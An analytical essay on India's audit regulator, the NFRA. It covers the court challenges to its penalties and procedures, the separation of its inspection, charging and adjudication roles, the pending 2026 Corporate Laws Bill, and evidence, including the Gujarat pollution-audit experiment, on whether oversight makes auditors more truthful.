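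Shah's five-year ban was severe by American standards. The NFRA cited three PCAOB cases against quality reviewers, each of which had ended in a one-year ban, suspension or restriction. It did not explain why Shah's ban was longer, though the sums at Reliance Capital were very large.

The auditors went to the Delhi High Court instead of the appellate tribunal, and challenged the law as well as the penalties. In *Vishal Dhiren Shah versus Union of India*, an order of 9 May 2024, two judges agreed to hear the case because they were already considering other challenges to section 132(4). They quoted the NFRA's findings at length and refused to suspend the penalties, which were due to take effect three days later.

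That changed in February 2025, when the Supreme Court directed that final orders already passed "will not be given effect to" while it considers an appeal by the NFRA. The High Court had just ruled on some of the other challenges, and the NFRA appealed against that ruling. In *CA Vinay Aggarwal versus Union of India*, the Delhi High Court recorded the Supreme Court's direction and put off 27 petitions, including the three from Reliance Capital's auditors, until the appeal is decided. The direction seems to cover those auditors' penalties, although the High Court did not say so explicitly.

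### Firm, partner and reviewer

Pathak argued that it had done its part by adopting sound quality policies and choosing good people. The NFRA disagreed, because a company appoints the firm as its auditor, which makes the firm responsible for the report, and because giving staff a policy does not amount to supervising them. Under the standard SA 220, the partner who leads the audit is also personally responsible, so neither Jha nor the firm could shift the blame to the other.

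Under the 2018 rules, a notice to a firm counts as notice to all its partners and employees, and the firm must name the partner who will answer it. If no present or former partner takes responsibility, the whole firm must answer, along with everyone who was a partner or employee at the time of the alleged misconduct. This discourages colleagues from shielding one another, but it could also force a junior employee who never saw the file to answer for the alleged misconduct.

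Auditors including the large firm Deloitte went to the Delhi High Court to challenge firms' liability for their partners' misconduct. *The Doctrine of Vicarious Liability of Auditors*, by Vasani, Shah and Lahoti, summarizes the arguments. The auditors said that punishing a firm also hurts partners who had no part in the misconduct, and that the law on limited liability partnerships protects those partners. The other side replied that a partner audits a company only because the company appointed the firm, and that the same law makes a partnership liable for wrongs its partners commit in the course of its business.

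In February 2025 the court agreed with the NFRA on this point and described liability as "a shared and unified responsibility". In the same judgment it quashed some of the NFRA's notices because of how the NFRA had combined investigating with judging, according to Mondaq's *Delhi HC on Vicarious Liability of Auditors*.

The court's reasoning on firms is persuasive. A firm earns the fee, and it would have little reason to supervise its partners if they alone could be punished. The risk to an uninvolved partner is less clear. According to Vasani and colleagues, the court accepted that partners are not personally liable for one another's wrongs, but said that this protection must be read in light of the firm's appointment as auditor.

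The quality reviewer's position is the least settled. Shah, the reviewer, argued that he was outside the audit team and that his role was to evaluate its judgements without making his own. The NFRA replied that a reviewer cannot evaluate a judgement objectively without forming an independent view. Shah had recorded some queries and Jha's answers, but nothing about Price Waterhouse's warnings or the missing provisions.

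Other reviewers deny that the NFRA has any power over them. The 2018 rules define an auditor as someone a company appoints to that role, and the company appoints the firm, not the reviewer, who may even come from outside the firm. But the Companies Act itself refers to misconduct by any member or firm of chartered accountants, which is broad enough to include a reviewer who belongs to the ICAI.

The Delhi High Court's *Charmi M Shah vs National Financial Reporting Authority* (2026) describes one such dispute. In January 2025 the court took the provisional view that the reviewer, Charmi Shah, was not an "auditor", and halted the case against her. The Supreme Court then told the NFRA to decide the question itself first. In September 2025 the NFRA decided that it had power over her because she was a member of the ICAI, and she went back to the High Court. On 27 February 2026 the court let the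 NFRA continue but barred it from making a final order before the next hearing, listed for 24 April. If the reviewers win, the NFRA will be able to punish the partner who signs a bad report but not the colleague whose job was to question it.

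## Can one body inspect auditors, accuse them and judge them?

At the NFRA, the same few people used to examine an audit, charge the auditor and decide the case. Auditors challenged this arrangement in *Deloitte Haskins & Sells v Union of India*, the case in which the Delhi High Court held firms responsible for their partners' audits. The petitioners included several individual accountants, as well as Deloitte and SRBC, which had audited companies in the failed IL&FS group. On 7 February 2025 Justices Yashwant Varma and Dharmesh Sharma upheld section 132 and the 2018 rules. But they quashed 11 show-cause notices and four final orders, according to CAalley's *Delhi HC quashes NFRA's 11 show-cause notices against CAs, audit firms* (2025).

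### The arguments the auditors lost

The NFRA opened on 1 October 2018, and the auditors argued that it could not punish them for audits finished before then. They relied on Article 20(1) of the Indian constitution, which forbids retroactive punishment. Casemine's *NFRA must separate Audit Quality Review and Disciplinary functions* reports that the court rejected this argument because the article covers crimes, whereas the NFRA's fines and bans are civil regulation. The court also found that Parliament had not created a new offence, since section 132 uses the 1949 Act's definition of misconduct. Parliament had changed who hears the case, and no auditor has a right to be heard in the older forum.

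That answer is more convincing for the definition of misconduct than for the penalties. The old law capped fines at 5 lakh rupees. Under section 132, an accountant practising alone who earned 40 lakh from the pump-maker could face a fine of 2 crore. Raising the maximum fortyfold after the audit is over looks retroactive, whether the fine is civil or criminal. The NFRA reduced the problem by promising to fine nobody more than 5 lakh for an audit completed before October 2018, and not to proceed against firms over such audits.

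Legal commentators disagree about whether the NFRA can review older audits. RawLaw's *Delhi High Court upholds validity of NFRA Rules and Section 132* reads the judgment as limiting section 132 to audits after 1 October 2018, while CAalley's *NFRA weighs options after Delhi HC junks notices to auditors* (2025) says the court endorsed the NFRA's power to review earlier ones. RawLaw's reading is hard to reconcile with the NFRA's promise, because a cap on fines for older audits would be unnecessary if the NFRA had no power over them. Casemine's account fits better. It says the court held that section 132 applies to individuals for older audits, and left the firms' argument undecided because the NFRA had agreed not to pursue the firms. The promise, as Casemine reports it, covers fines and does not mention bans, so an individual could apparently still be barred from audit work for years over an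 audit from 2017.

The firms' objection to being held responsible for their partners also failed, partly because section 147 of the Companies Act already provides for joint and several liability, which lets a claimant recover the whole sum from any one of those liable.

The auditors also called the procedure unfair. The NFRA decides cases mainly on the audit file. It had refused to let auditors cross-examine witnesses and had required auditors to appear in person without a lawyer, though it later dropped that requirement. The court accepted a quick procedure based on documents. Auditing standards require auditors to record their work fully, and SA 230, the standard on documentation, does not let a spoken explanation replace a missing record. Cross-examination is necessary only when the NFRA relies on what a witness said. The NFRA must show that misconduct is more likely than not, a lower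 standard than in a criminal trial.

This is mostly convincing, since an auditor who tested the March invoices should be able to point to the page that records the test. But some disputes are about conversations. For example, Reliance Capital's auditors said that Price Waterhouse had resisted their efforts to discuss its concerns. If the file holds only one side's letters, questioning the Price Waterhouse partner might be the best way to find out what happened.

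### Why the court still quashed the charges

After inspecting an audit, the NFRA can write an audit quality review report on how the firm did the work and where it fell short. In the IL&FS cases, the chairperson and full-time members, sitting as the executive body, finalised these reports, which contained definite findings of misconduct. The same body then used the reports to decide whether to start disciplinary proceedings. JurisHour quotes the court's objection to "a common complement of persons" making the findings and then "sitting upon that very opinion".

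Suppose three members inspect the pump-maker's audit and publish a report that the firm was grossly negligent over the March sales. Months later they send the firm a notice asking why they should not punish it for gross negligence, and the firm replies with a good explanation of how it chose its sample. To accept it, the members would have to admit that their own published report was wrong. They might well do so, but an outsider would have reason to doubt it. The auditors did not have to prove that any member was actually biased, because the court's test was whether there was a reasonable likelihood of bias.

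The court drew on *L.K. Ratna*, an earlier case about the ICAI. That case established that people who prepare an inquiry report should not also decide guilt. The profession's own disciplinary system had therefore had the same problem before the NFRA did.

The court also relied on the wording of the law. Section 132 provides for the NFRA to work through divisions, and the 2018 rules repeatedly refer to the "concerned division". This wording narrows the ruling. According to Casemine's account of the remedy, the NFRA could still decide whether to charge an auditor, as long as a division that took no part in the review made the decision.

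On those terms, the NFRA could restart the cases from the show-cause notice. The new division had to treat the review report as a preliminary view that the evidence might overturn.

The NFRA's show-cause notice only asked the auditor for an answer, but the executive body that sent it would also rule on the reply. Anyone who brings a charge has already formed a view, which matters little if an impartial judge then hears the case. At the NFRA, the auditor would reach such a judge only on appeal, by which time a ban could already have taken effect.

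### The appeal to the Supreme Court

The NFRA filed papers in the Supreme Court on 11 February 2025, four days after the judgment. According to International Accounting Bulletin, it argued that the High Court had departed from earlier rulings by the appellate tribunal and the Supreme Court. The Supreme Court of India's *Office Report of Fresh Case* (2025) lists two appeals by auditors against the NFRA that the court dismissed in 2024. It gives no reasons for the dismissals, so it is hard to tell how much they help the NFRA on this point.

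At the hearing on 17 February, the Solicitor General, Tushar Mehta, gave a more practical defence. He said the NFRA had only three members and could not work in divisions "in a strict sense". The judges replied that the ministry's rules seemed to provide for divisions. They also pointed to customs law, under which one authority issues the notice and another decides the case. CAalley's *SC underlines need for separation of investigation and adjudication in NFRA proceedings* (2025) reports the exchange.

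The Supreme Court of India did not suspend the High Court's judgment. Its interim order in *National Financial Reporting Authority versus Snehal N. Muzoomdar & Anr* (2025) put earlier penalties on hold. The order also let the NFRA continue cases in which it had neither written a review report nor made a final order. The NFRA could collect evidence and hear auditors in those cases, but could not reach a verdict.

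Prasad (2025), in *NFRA can rule on penal powers*, reported a second Supreme Court order, dated 7 March 2025, that is easy to confuse with this one. The March order concerns the separate dispute over quality reviewers and did not settle who may inspect and who may judge.

More than a year later, Press Trust of India's *NFRA sets up 4 separate functional divisions* (2026) reported on 1 May that the appeal was still pending. No later ruling has come to light, so it may well remain undecided in December 2026. After proceedings in the Supreme Court on 16 April 2026, the NFRA had split itself into four divisions through its order of 28 April, *Creation of Functional Divisions within the National Financial Reporting Authority* (2026). This interim order lasts until Parliament passes the pending Bill and new rules follow, or until the Supreme Court disposes of the cases, whichever comes first.

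### Four people, four divisions

Under the April order, each case passes through four divisions. Smita Jhingran's division monitors and inspects audit firms and decides whether a matter deserves investigation. P. Daniel's division investigates and collects evidence. Sushil Kumar Jaiswal's division decides whether the findings give sufficient cause to act. The chairperson's division then issues the show-cause notice, hears the auditor and makes the final order. No member may work on the same case in more than one division.

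This meets the High Court's main objection, because the member who inspects an audit has no say in the charge or the verdict. It falls a little short of the customs example, since the chairperson still sends the notice and rules on the reply. The risk of prejudgment is smaller than before, as the chairperson has not investigated the case and has no findings to defend, but the chairperson still has to put the accusation in writing before hearing the defence. Letting Jaiswal's division issue the notice would remove that problem without adding members.

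If a member withdraws because of a conflict of interest, falls ill or resigns, the NFRA's chairperson chooses who takes over the affected cases. The judge in a case may therefore pick its investigator. It would be safer to use a rota or let the NFRA's secretary choose.

Separation takes some extra work, though perhaps less than Mehta's argument suggests. Suppose an audit file takes ten days to master. Under the old system, three members who each read it properly would spend a total of thirty days on it. With separation, four members reading it in turn would spend forty. The case may also take longer because each member has to wait for the one before, and the NFRA was already slow.

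The larger drawback is that one member now judges the auditor, instead of three deciding together. The NFRA has four full-time members, including the chairperson, and none of them may serve in two divisions on the same case, so each stage has exactly one member. The member who judges is new to the case but can impose a ten-year ban alone. Three members who argue with each other may catch a mistake that one would miss, even if all three started with the same view.

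It also leaves no room for vacancies. If the NFRA had only three members, one of them would have to handle two stages of any case that went through all four divisions, which the order forbids. The NFRA had only two full-time members in March 2025.

A body with four members could manage with fewer stages. One member could both inspect and investigate, since the work is similar and neither task involves accusing or judging anyone. A second could decide whether to charge, and the other two could hear the case together. Even a body of three could assign a different member to each of these three jobs, so a shortage of members is not a good reason to give them all to the same people.

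Separating inspection, accusation and judgment places some burden on any regulator of this size, but combining them delayed the NFRA's cases. The earliest of the quashed notices dated from January 2020, and five years later the NFRA had to go back to the notice stage. The auditors had spent those years under accusations that nobody had properly decided, and investors gained nothing from the delay.

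Separation may also make inspections more useful. A firm that expects its inspector to become its judge has good reason to hand over as little as possible and dispute every criticism. It might be more open with an inspector who can recommend improvements but can't ban anyone. That benefit would be limited at the NFRA, because the inspector can still refer a matter for investigation.

### Other ways to keep the jobs apart

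Parliament could go further and move the verdict out of the NFRA. The NFRA would investigate and bring charges, and an independent tribunal would hear both sides and set the penalty. This would give auditors the strongest protection, because the judge would not answer to the NFRA's chairperson or share an office with the investigator. All four NFRA members could then work on inspections and charges. But Parliament would have to amend section 132, and the tribunal would need people who can follow an argument about loan provisions. The appellate tribunal already reviews the NFRA's penalties, so if it heard cases first, auditors would need somewhere else to appeal.

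A much easier step is to make inspection findings provisional, as the High Court required. A report might state that the file contains no test of the March sales, and leave open whether this amounts to gross negligence. The next member to read it would then be under less pressure to agree with a conclusion already reached. But careful wording is unlikely to be enough unless different people handle the later stages. An inspector who thinks the auditor was negligent will not become neutral by writing "appears to have been". Readers may also miss that the findings are provisional, so if the NFRA publishes a critical report, a client may drop the audit firm long before anyone decides whether there was misconduct.

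The NFRA could partly separate these roles by having its staff inspect firms and sign the reports. The members would see a report only when deciding whether to charge. This would free them to sit in pairs or threes, but the staff would still work for the members and might learn what sort of report pleases them.

A standing list of outside adjudicators, paid by the case, would avoid that problem and cost less than a new tribunal. Two of them could sit with the chairperson, so that no one person decided on a ban. Suitable adjudicators would be hard to find, because many of the people best able to judge an audit file have worked for audit firms and some hope to again. The NFRA would therefore need strict rules on conflicts of interest to avoid bringing back the self-regulation it was meant to replace.

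## Why does India now want to register auditors as well as punish them?

The company, its audit committee and the auditor settle an audit appointment among themselves, and the NFRA has no say. Even an auditor already facing disciplinary charges can take on new clients without asking the NFRA, as a partner at a large firm points out in CAalley's *NFRA set to get a legal backing to ask audit firms for more disclosures* (2026). Auditors of covered companies must file a yearly return, Form NFRA-2, about their audits, quality controls and independence, but compliance is weak, and they don't have to file anything before an appointment. If the pump-maker hires a firm whose last two clients collapsed, the NFRA may not examine that firm until a third client collapses.

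A Bill now before Parliament would require auditors to report to the NFRA before they start work. Finance and corporate affairs minister Nirmala Sitharaman introduced the Corporate Laws (Amendment) Bill in the lower house on 23 March 2026. The government sent it to a joint committee of both houses, which the law firm Cyril Amarchand Mangaldas called a relatively uncommon choice in *The Corporate Laws Amendment Bill 2026* (2026). The committee received more than 900 suggestions, according to Fox Mandal's *Joint Committee Recommends Changes to Corporate Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026*. It heard the ICAI and the NFRA in June, according to a schedule from the independent non-profit PRS Legislative Research. On 3 August it endorsed most of the Bill but asked for many changes to the part on the NFRA.

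### Notice before appointment

TaxGuru's *NFRA's New Avatar From Watchdog to Enforcer* quotes the new clauses. Under section 132A, nobody could become the auditor of a covered company without giving the NFRA their ICAI registration details. Auditors would also have to file documents or returns, with a fee, in the form and by the date the NFRA sets.

A firm that failed to file would owe 25,000 rupees plus 500 for each further day, up to 25 lakh. That maximum would have little practical effect, since a firm would take more than thirteen years to reach it. Filing a year late would cost about 2 lakh, which a firm earning 40 lakh from the pump-maker alone could easily afford, and the committee wants the penalty lower. The penalty for false information would be twice as much. The notice has more force than the returns, because a firm can't take the job without sending it.

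Experts quoted by CAalley expect the NFRA to ask about pending disciplinary cases and ties to global accounting networks. This information could help it decide which firms to inspect, which matters a lot because it inspects so few. A firm with three partners and sixty listed clients, for example, should probably be inspected before one with three partners and two clients. The NFRA could gather some of this information from company reports, but a complete register would be quicker to search and harder for firms to avoid.

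The Bill would also help prevent conflicts of interest. For classes of companies that the government would specify, auditors could not sell other services to a client, its parent or its subsidiaries during the audit or for three years after their term ends. An auditor that hopes to win a consulting contract from a client after its term has a reason to go easy on that client during the audit.

### Why this is not a licence

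Under Section 132A, auditors report to the NFRA a registration that the ICAI has already granted. The clause contains no test of competence or ground for refusal, so the NFRA does not decide who is good enough to audit.

Some auditors doubt that the NFRA would stop there. A senior partner at one of the Big Four accounting networks told a newspaper, in a report reposted by CAalley, that the NFRA would "see whether a firm is fit to do audit or not". The partner also thought it might stop a firm from auditing if the firm hadn't filed its NFRA-2 return. The wording doesn't support that fear, because appointment depends on the notice and the only penalty for a missing return is financial.

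The partner has more reason to worry about Section 132C, which would let the NFRA give auditors any directions it considers appropriate if it is satisfied that the public interest or the interest of investors or creditors requires them. Those directions might well include an order to take on no new listed clients, and a firm that disobeyed could owe up to 1 crore rupees. The committee wants the NFRA to hold an enquiry before it issues a direction, and wants lower penalties for disobedience. An enquiry would let the firm present its side, but would not limit what the NFRA could then order.

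The NFRA can already debar auditors, which gives it something close to a licensing body's power to withdraw permission. The Bill would also let it know who was entering the market, but not refuse anyone entry. That is sensible as long as the ICAI's admissions keep out people who can't audit. They do so only up to a point, because an accountant who qualified twenty years ago may now run a firm with too few staff to audit a bank. But to license bank auditors, the NFRA would have to define what makes a firm fit for the job and check every applicant, and it already struggles to inspect a handful of firms.

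The PCAOB, which keeps its own register of audit firms, requires each firm to file a detailed annual report on the audit opinions it has issued, its clients, its fees and the other services it sells, according to CAalley. The NFRA has often followed its American and British counterparts, so its returns may end up similar. But its register would be based on the ICAI's. Firms must tell the ICAI when partners join or leave, but they file no annual form with it, so an entry can go out of date if a firm forgets to report a change. The new returns would be the NFRA's main protection against copying outdated entries.

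### Between a caution and a ban

Under the Companies Act, the NFRA can currently only fine or ban auditors, although the 2018 rules also let it issue a caution. The Bill would let it issue an advisory, a censure or a warning, order extra professional training, or refer the matter to the central government.

Suppose the pump-maker's auditor tested the right invoices from March, but the junior staff never recorded how they chose them. The minimum penalties are a six-month ban and, for a firm, a fine of 5 lakh rupees, but a training order would do more to teach the staff to keep a proper file. The lighter sanctions also carry a risk, because a busy regulator may choose a warning that nobody will appeal over a ban that would end up in court. TaxGuru ranks the sanctions in five levels, but the clause itself only lists them, with no rule on which offence deserves which.

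A warning would not be much quicker to issue than a fine. The new sanctions are in the same provision as the old ones, so the NFRA would still have to prove misconduct first, which currently means taking the case through four divisions. For a small fault, recommending an improvement after an inspection would usually be easier.

The Bill would also widen what counts as misconduct. It would extend the profession's own lists to include any breach of the Companies Act, or of the rules and regulations under it, that falls within the NFRA's remit. The NFRA would write some of those regulations itself. A firm that filed its return two months late would owe a penalty of about 55,000 rupees, but the NFRA might also treat the delay as misconduct, for which the fine starts at 500,000 rupees. According to Fox Mandal, the committee wants to confine misconduct to audit matters. This would probably spare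 firms that are only late with their paperwork, though the NFRA could argue that a return about audits is an audit matter.

The harshest new clause punishes auditors who ignore the NFRA's orders or don't pay their fines within ninety days, or another period set in the order. An individual could face up to six months in prison or a criminal fine of 1 to 5 lakh rupees. A firm could be fined 5 to 25 lakh, and the NFRA could extend a ban. The committee would drop the prison term and keep the criminal fine, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Joint Parliamentary Committee Report Summary*, because much of the Bill is meant to remove criminal penalties from company law. This would weaken deterrence only slightly, because an auditor who wants to keep working has more to fear from a longer ban than from a few lakh in fines. The criminal fine would still have some effect on retired auditors, who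 can ignore a ban.

### More power for the NFRA, and for ministers

The NFRA is not now a legal person separate from the government. The Bill would make it a "body corporate", able to own property, sign contracts and sue in its own name. It would also get its own fund, made up of government grants, fees, investment income and other sources the government approves. The list does not include fines, although TaxGuru assumes they would go into the fund. Leaving them out is better, because a regulator funded by fines has a reason to find people guilty.

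The NFRA could set fees for the auditors it oversees. To replace its 2024-25 grant of 44 crore rupees, a thousand auditors would each have to pay 4.4 lakh. A Big Four firm could easily afford that, but it would ruin a sole practitioner with one small listed client. The fees would therefore have to rise with firm size, or the grant would have to continue.

Other clauses would give the government more control over the NFRA. The NFRA would have to obey written directions on questions of policy, and the government would have the final say on what counts as policy. That should rule out an instruction to convict a named auditor, but it might allow an instruction to be lenient with the auditors of state-owned banks during a banking crisis.

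The government could also "supersede" the NFRA by removing the chairperson and all the members at once and giving their powers to people of its choice for up to six months. The grounds are a grave emergency, persistent failure to follow the government's directions, and the public interest. The government would have to inform Parliament immediately. Supersession would let it bypass the rules that now protect each member from early removal, and "public interest" can be interpreted very broadly.

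The Bill would have let the NFRA write the regulations on how it investigates and appoint its own secretary and staff, but the parliamentary committee wants the government to keep both powers. The committee has a good argument on investigations, since a body that accuses people should not also write the procedure for accusing them. The case for letting ministers choose the staff is weaker, because the staff will handle cases about state-owned companies.

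The Bill would replace the requirement to work through divisions with the clause on corporate status. This could matter a great deal to the dispute in the courts, because the Delhi High Court relied on that requirement. The Bill would also drop the provision on who heads each division. None of the clauses TaxGuru quotes requires different people to inspect, charge and judge. The full-time members could delegate their powers to one member, an officer or a committee, so they could separate these roles but would not have to. The interim order of April 2026 would not fill this gap for long.

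The High Court's other ground, the likelihood of bias, doesn't depend on the word "divisions", so the NFRA could not safely return to its old procedure. It would be odd to leave this to more litigation when Parliament could settle it with a sentence forbidding any member to judge an auditor whom that member has inspected or charged.

### What the ICAI wants changed

The ICAI has asked the ministry for at least three independent practising auditors on the NFRA's governing body, Dey reported on 21 September 2026. (Dey gives that body 15 members, though the present rules provide for thirteen.) The ICAI's president and two of its board heads already sit on it. The ICAI also wants the NFRA to use its powers only with the governing body's approval. If Parliament accepted both proposals, practising auditors, who now have no vote on discipline, could vote on cases against their competitors. The NFRA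 needs people who know how audits work, but the Bill would let it hire them as experts, without a vote.

The ICAI also asks for a five-year limit on opening investigations, for the sake of certainty and finality. Some limit is reasonable, because memories fade, colleagues move on, and an accountant shouldn't have to worry forever about an audit from early in a career. This one would not have protected Reliance Capital's auditors, since the NFRA asked for their file a little over two years after they signed. The proposal, as Dey reports it, leaves open when the five years would start. If they ran from each signature, the limit would give auditors the most protection in long, well-hidden frauds like Satyam's. It would be fairer to start the five years when the NFRA could first have learned of the problem.

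The ICAI wants auditors to have a clear route of appeal to the company law tribunals, with a stay available while the appeal is pending. Auditors already have both options, so the request would change little unless stays became routine. If they did, an auditor banned for ten years could keep signing accounts until the appeal ended. A tribunal that decides each case separately can suspend only the doubtful bans.

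The ICAI opposed prison for unpaid fines and wanted rule-making to stay with the government, and the committee broadly agreed on both points. The ICAI also opposes making the NFRA a body corporate. The profession, which lost its biggest cases to the NFRA, apparently prefers dealing with ministers to dealing with a more independent regulator. ICAI officials told Dey that the government had accepted most of their suggestions, though Dey doesn't identify which.

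### Where the Bill stands

Parliament had almost certainly not passed the Bill by 5 December 2026. In September, Dey reported that the government was still working on it and expected to bring a revised version to the winter session. Prokerala's *Winter Session of Parliament to commence on Dec 21* lists three Bills as approved in early December, and they dealt with electoral boundaries and a quota for women. Outlook India's *Parliament To Meet For 10 Days In Winter Session From Dec 21* gives the session's dates as 21 to 30 December, which leaves little time for a Bill on which its committee made 169 numbered observations and recommendations.

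Even if the bill passes, auditors would not have to register immediately. The government would choose when each part of the law takes effect, as it did with the original section 132, and section 132A has its own starting date.

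## Does oversight make auditors more truthful?

In August 2025 a member of India's upper house asked how effective the NFRA had been in improving audits over the previous five years. The minister replied with a list of its actions, which included issuing 94 disciplinary orders and acting against 84 chartered accountants and 19 audit firms (TaxGuru, *NFRA Actions on Audit Failures and Transparency*, 2025). These figures show that the NFRA punishes auditors, but not whether this has made auditors more truthful. Most of the evidence on that question comes from elsewhere.

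### The disciplinary record

Most of those penalised were temporarily banned from auditing. Taxscan's *Audit Regulator Falls Silent* counts 85 bans, lasting from six months to ten years, among 103 accountants penalised between 2022 and 2025. The 103 probably combines the minister's figures of 84 accountants and 19 firms. If so, about five in six of those penalised received a ban.

There appears to be no published total of the fines. Individual fines vary so widely that a few large cases would make up most of any total. Reliance Capital's auditors owe 4.5 crore rupees between them if the courts uphold their penalties. Outlook Business' *S Kumars Nationwide Ltd Case* reports that the NFRA fined that company's auditor 5 lakh rupees and barred him for five years.

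The orders also come late. NFRA's annual report for 2024-25 describes 15 of that year's 23 orders. The median one concerned accounts for the year to March 2019, so the typical delay was between five and six years from the end of the financial year. The slowest order concerned DB Realty's accounts for the year to March 2016, and the quickest two covered audits up to March 2022.

Not all of the delay is the NFRA's fault. The S Kumars audit covered a period that ended in September 2014, but a finance ministry intelligence bureau didn't send the NFRA information about the company until September 2022. Still, an auditor tempted to sign bad accounts in 2014 had little reason to worry about a penalty that far away.

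Taxscan reported around the end of 2025 that the NFRA had published no orders for ten months, and suggested staff shortages or procedural delays as the cause. The NFRA's *Documents* page also lists none between November 2025 and March 2026. The most likely cause of the gap is the Supreme Court's interim order of February 2025, which stopped the NFRA from reaching verdicts while its appeal was pending.

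Two open cases suggest that large investigations would be slow even without the litigation. IndusInd Bank found discrepancies in its accounts for derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an exchange rate. Business Today's *IndusInd Bank sacks former CEO Sumant Kathpalia, invokes clawback clause* (2026) puts the lapses at 1,960 crore rupees. The chief executive resigned in April 2025 after the discovery. In July 2026 the NFRA's chairperson, Nitin Gupta, said the investigation might take even longer because it involved several years and several auditors, according to IANS's *NFRA begins probe into Rajesh Exports financial misstatement case* (2026). IANS's *IndusInd Bank dismisses ex-CEO Kathpalia, invokes clawback provisions* (2026) reports that the bank finished its own disciplinary inquiry under a retired judge and dismissed the former chief executive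 that November.

The other case concerns Rajesh Exports, a gold refiner. The securities regulator alleges discrepancies of 15.15 trillion rupees in the company's financial statements over an extended period, and it referred the company's auditors to the NFRA in June 2026. Gupta confirmed a month later that work had begun, but gave no completion date. His caution is reasonable, since a hurried case might punish the wrong auditor or fail on appeal. But if these cases take as long as the median order, the auditors will not know the outcome until the 2030s.

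Appeals could show how often the NFRA gets a case wrong, but no count of appeals won and lost has been found, and a few individual cases can't establish an error rate. TaxGuru's *CA Som Prakash Aggarwal Vs National Financial Reporting Authority* describes one such case, in which a partner and his firm appealed over their audit of Vikas WSP for the year to March 2020. The NFRA had issued separate orders in September 2022 and April 2024, and had fined the partner 3 lakh rupees and barred him for three years.

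### What inspectors found at the large firms

The NFRA began inspecting audit firms in December 2022. In 2024-25 it inspected seven firms or groups of firms, including the Indian affiliates of PwC, KPMG and Deloitte, and examined 25 of their audits.

The most common weakness was in checking deals between a company and its related parties, such as its directors' other businesses. Auditors are supposed to test whether these deals were at arm's length, meaning on terms strangers would have agreed to. The NFRA found that the Price Waterhouse firms, Deloitte, and Walker Chandiok (a member of the Grant Thornton network) had not tested this adequately. It also found deficiencies in four of the five audits it examined at Lodha & Co., a smaller firm.

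The NFRA also criticised firms' independence. Walker Chandiok did not clearly accept that it had to count the whole Grant Thornton network when checking for conflicts of interest. The NFRA concluded there was "no assurance" that the firm met the independence rules. It advised KPMG's affiliate, BSR, to review its policy on KPMG firms that sold other services to the overseas subsidiaries of Indian audit clients.

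In response, MSKA told the NFRA that other firms in its network would no longer sell non-audit services to MSKA's audit clients, and SRBC made the same decision with some exceptions. These new policies are the best evidence that the NFRA has changed anything, but they don't show that audits have become more accurate. The client also still chooses the auditor and pays the audit fee.

Five of the seven inspections were return visits, in which the NFRA checked whether firms had fixed earlier problems. Return visits could eventually allow a before-and-after comparison, but this round did not, because most of the audits examined were for the year to March 2023. Auditors would have finished many of them before they could act on the first reports. Inspectors also concentrated on related-party deals, controls over revenue, and assets that may have lost value, so their findings can't be used to estimate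 a failure rate for audits in general.

The next round of inspections is larger. NewsDrum's *NFRA to issue inspection reports of 10 audit firms this fiscal* describes five teams examining 42 audits at ten firms, starting in March 2025. The NFRA published four of the reports on 16 March 2026, about a year later. Inspection is therefore much quicker than discipline, and a firm can still correct its methods before the next audit season.

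### What no count of penalties can show

The number of orders the NFRA issues is a poor measure of whether auditors have become more truthful. If it issues 40 orders next year instead of 23, that could mean that auditors have become worse, that the NFRA has hired more investigators, or that a backlog has cleared after the Supreme Court ruled. A fall to 10 would be equally hard to interpret. The figures can also mislead, as they did when orders stopped in February 2025 although auditors surely kept making mistakes.

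Counting the NFRA's orders is unreliable because one audit can produce more than one, as the Vikas WSP audit did. Outlook Business' *NFRA Bans 2 Entities For Professional Misconduct In Seya Industries Matter* reports that another auditor's three-year ban runs concurrently with an order the NFRA made against him in April 2023. A second, concurrent ban adds to the count but may keep the auditor out of work for little or no extra time.

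The larger difficulty is that successful deterrence leaves no record. If the pump-maker's auditor reads about a ten-year ban and insists on the lower profit of 46 crore, there is no case to count. Detecting the effect would require comparing many companies' true profits with the profits their auditors approved, before and after the NFRA began its work.

Nobody seems to have measured whether the NFRA has made auditors more truthful. Free Press Journal's *Government Eyes Stronger Financial Transparency* (2026) reports that Smita Jhingran, the member who runs the NFRA's inspections, told a workshop in November 2026 that yearly inspections matter for improving audit quality, but it reports no measurement. Bhattacharjee, writing in *Audit trail* after the NFRA's first five years, credited it with disciplining auditors and pushing for reforms but thought it had failed to capture the interest of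 company boardrooms. Both are impressions, and Jhingran has an interest in the inspections being seen to work.

### Paying pollution auditors differently

The Gujarat experiment by Duflo and colleagues had the independent measure that financial audits lack.

Gujarat already regulated its pollution auditors. Audit teams had to meet technical standards and be recertified every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years running. An auditor caught filing inaccurate reports could lose its certificate, and the regulator could void its reports on other plants. These rules amounted to licensing, compulsory rotation and something close to debarment, at least on paper, but auditors still reported false readings on a large scale.

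Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned about half to a new system for 2009 and 2010, and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

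- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, typically within two weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

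Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or roughly 80%. Plants were assigned at random, so those under the new system were unlikely to be easier to audit honestly.

Better auditors might have volunteered for the new system, so the researchers looked at firms that worked under both systems at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as lawful at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. Their staff, training and professional ethics were presumably the same in both places, so the new system itself must have caused much of the difference.

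Auditors at treated plants still reported some false readings. They placed 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, while in the repeat tests only 14% fell there.

Pollution fell too. When the researchers measured emissions about six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at treated plants than at untreated ones (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of this was water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts.

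Those plants were the most likely to face a serious penalty if an audit was truthful. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so in under 10% of cases. Truthful audits reduced pollution where a serious penalty was likely to follow. The experiment shifted the threat of punishment to the plants that caused the harm, so it is not evidence that a regulator can do without punishment.

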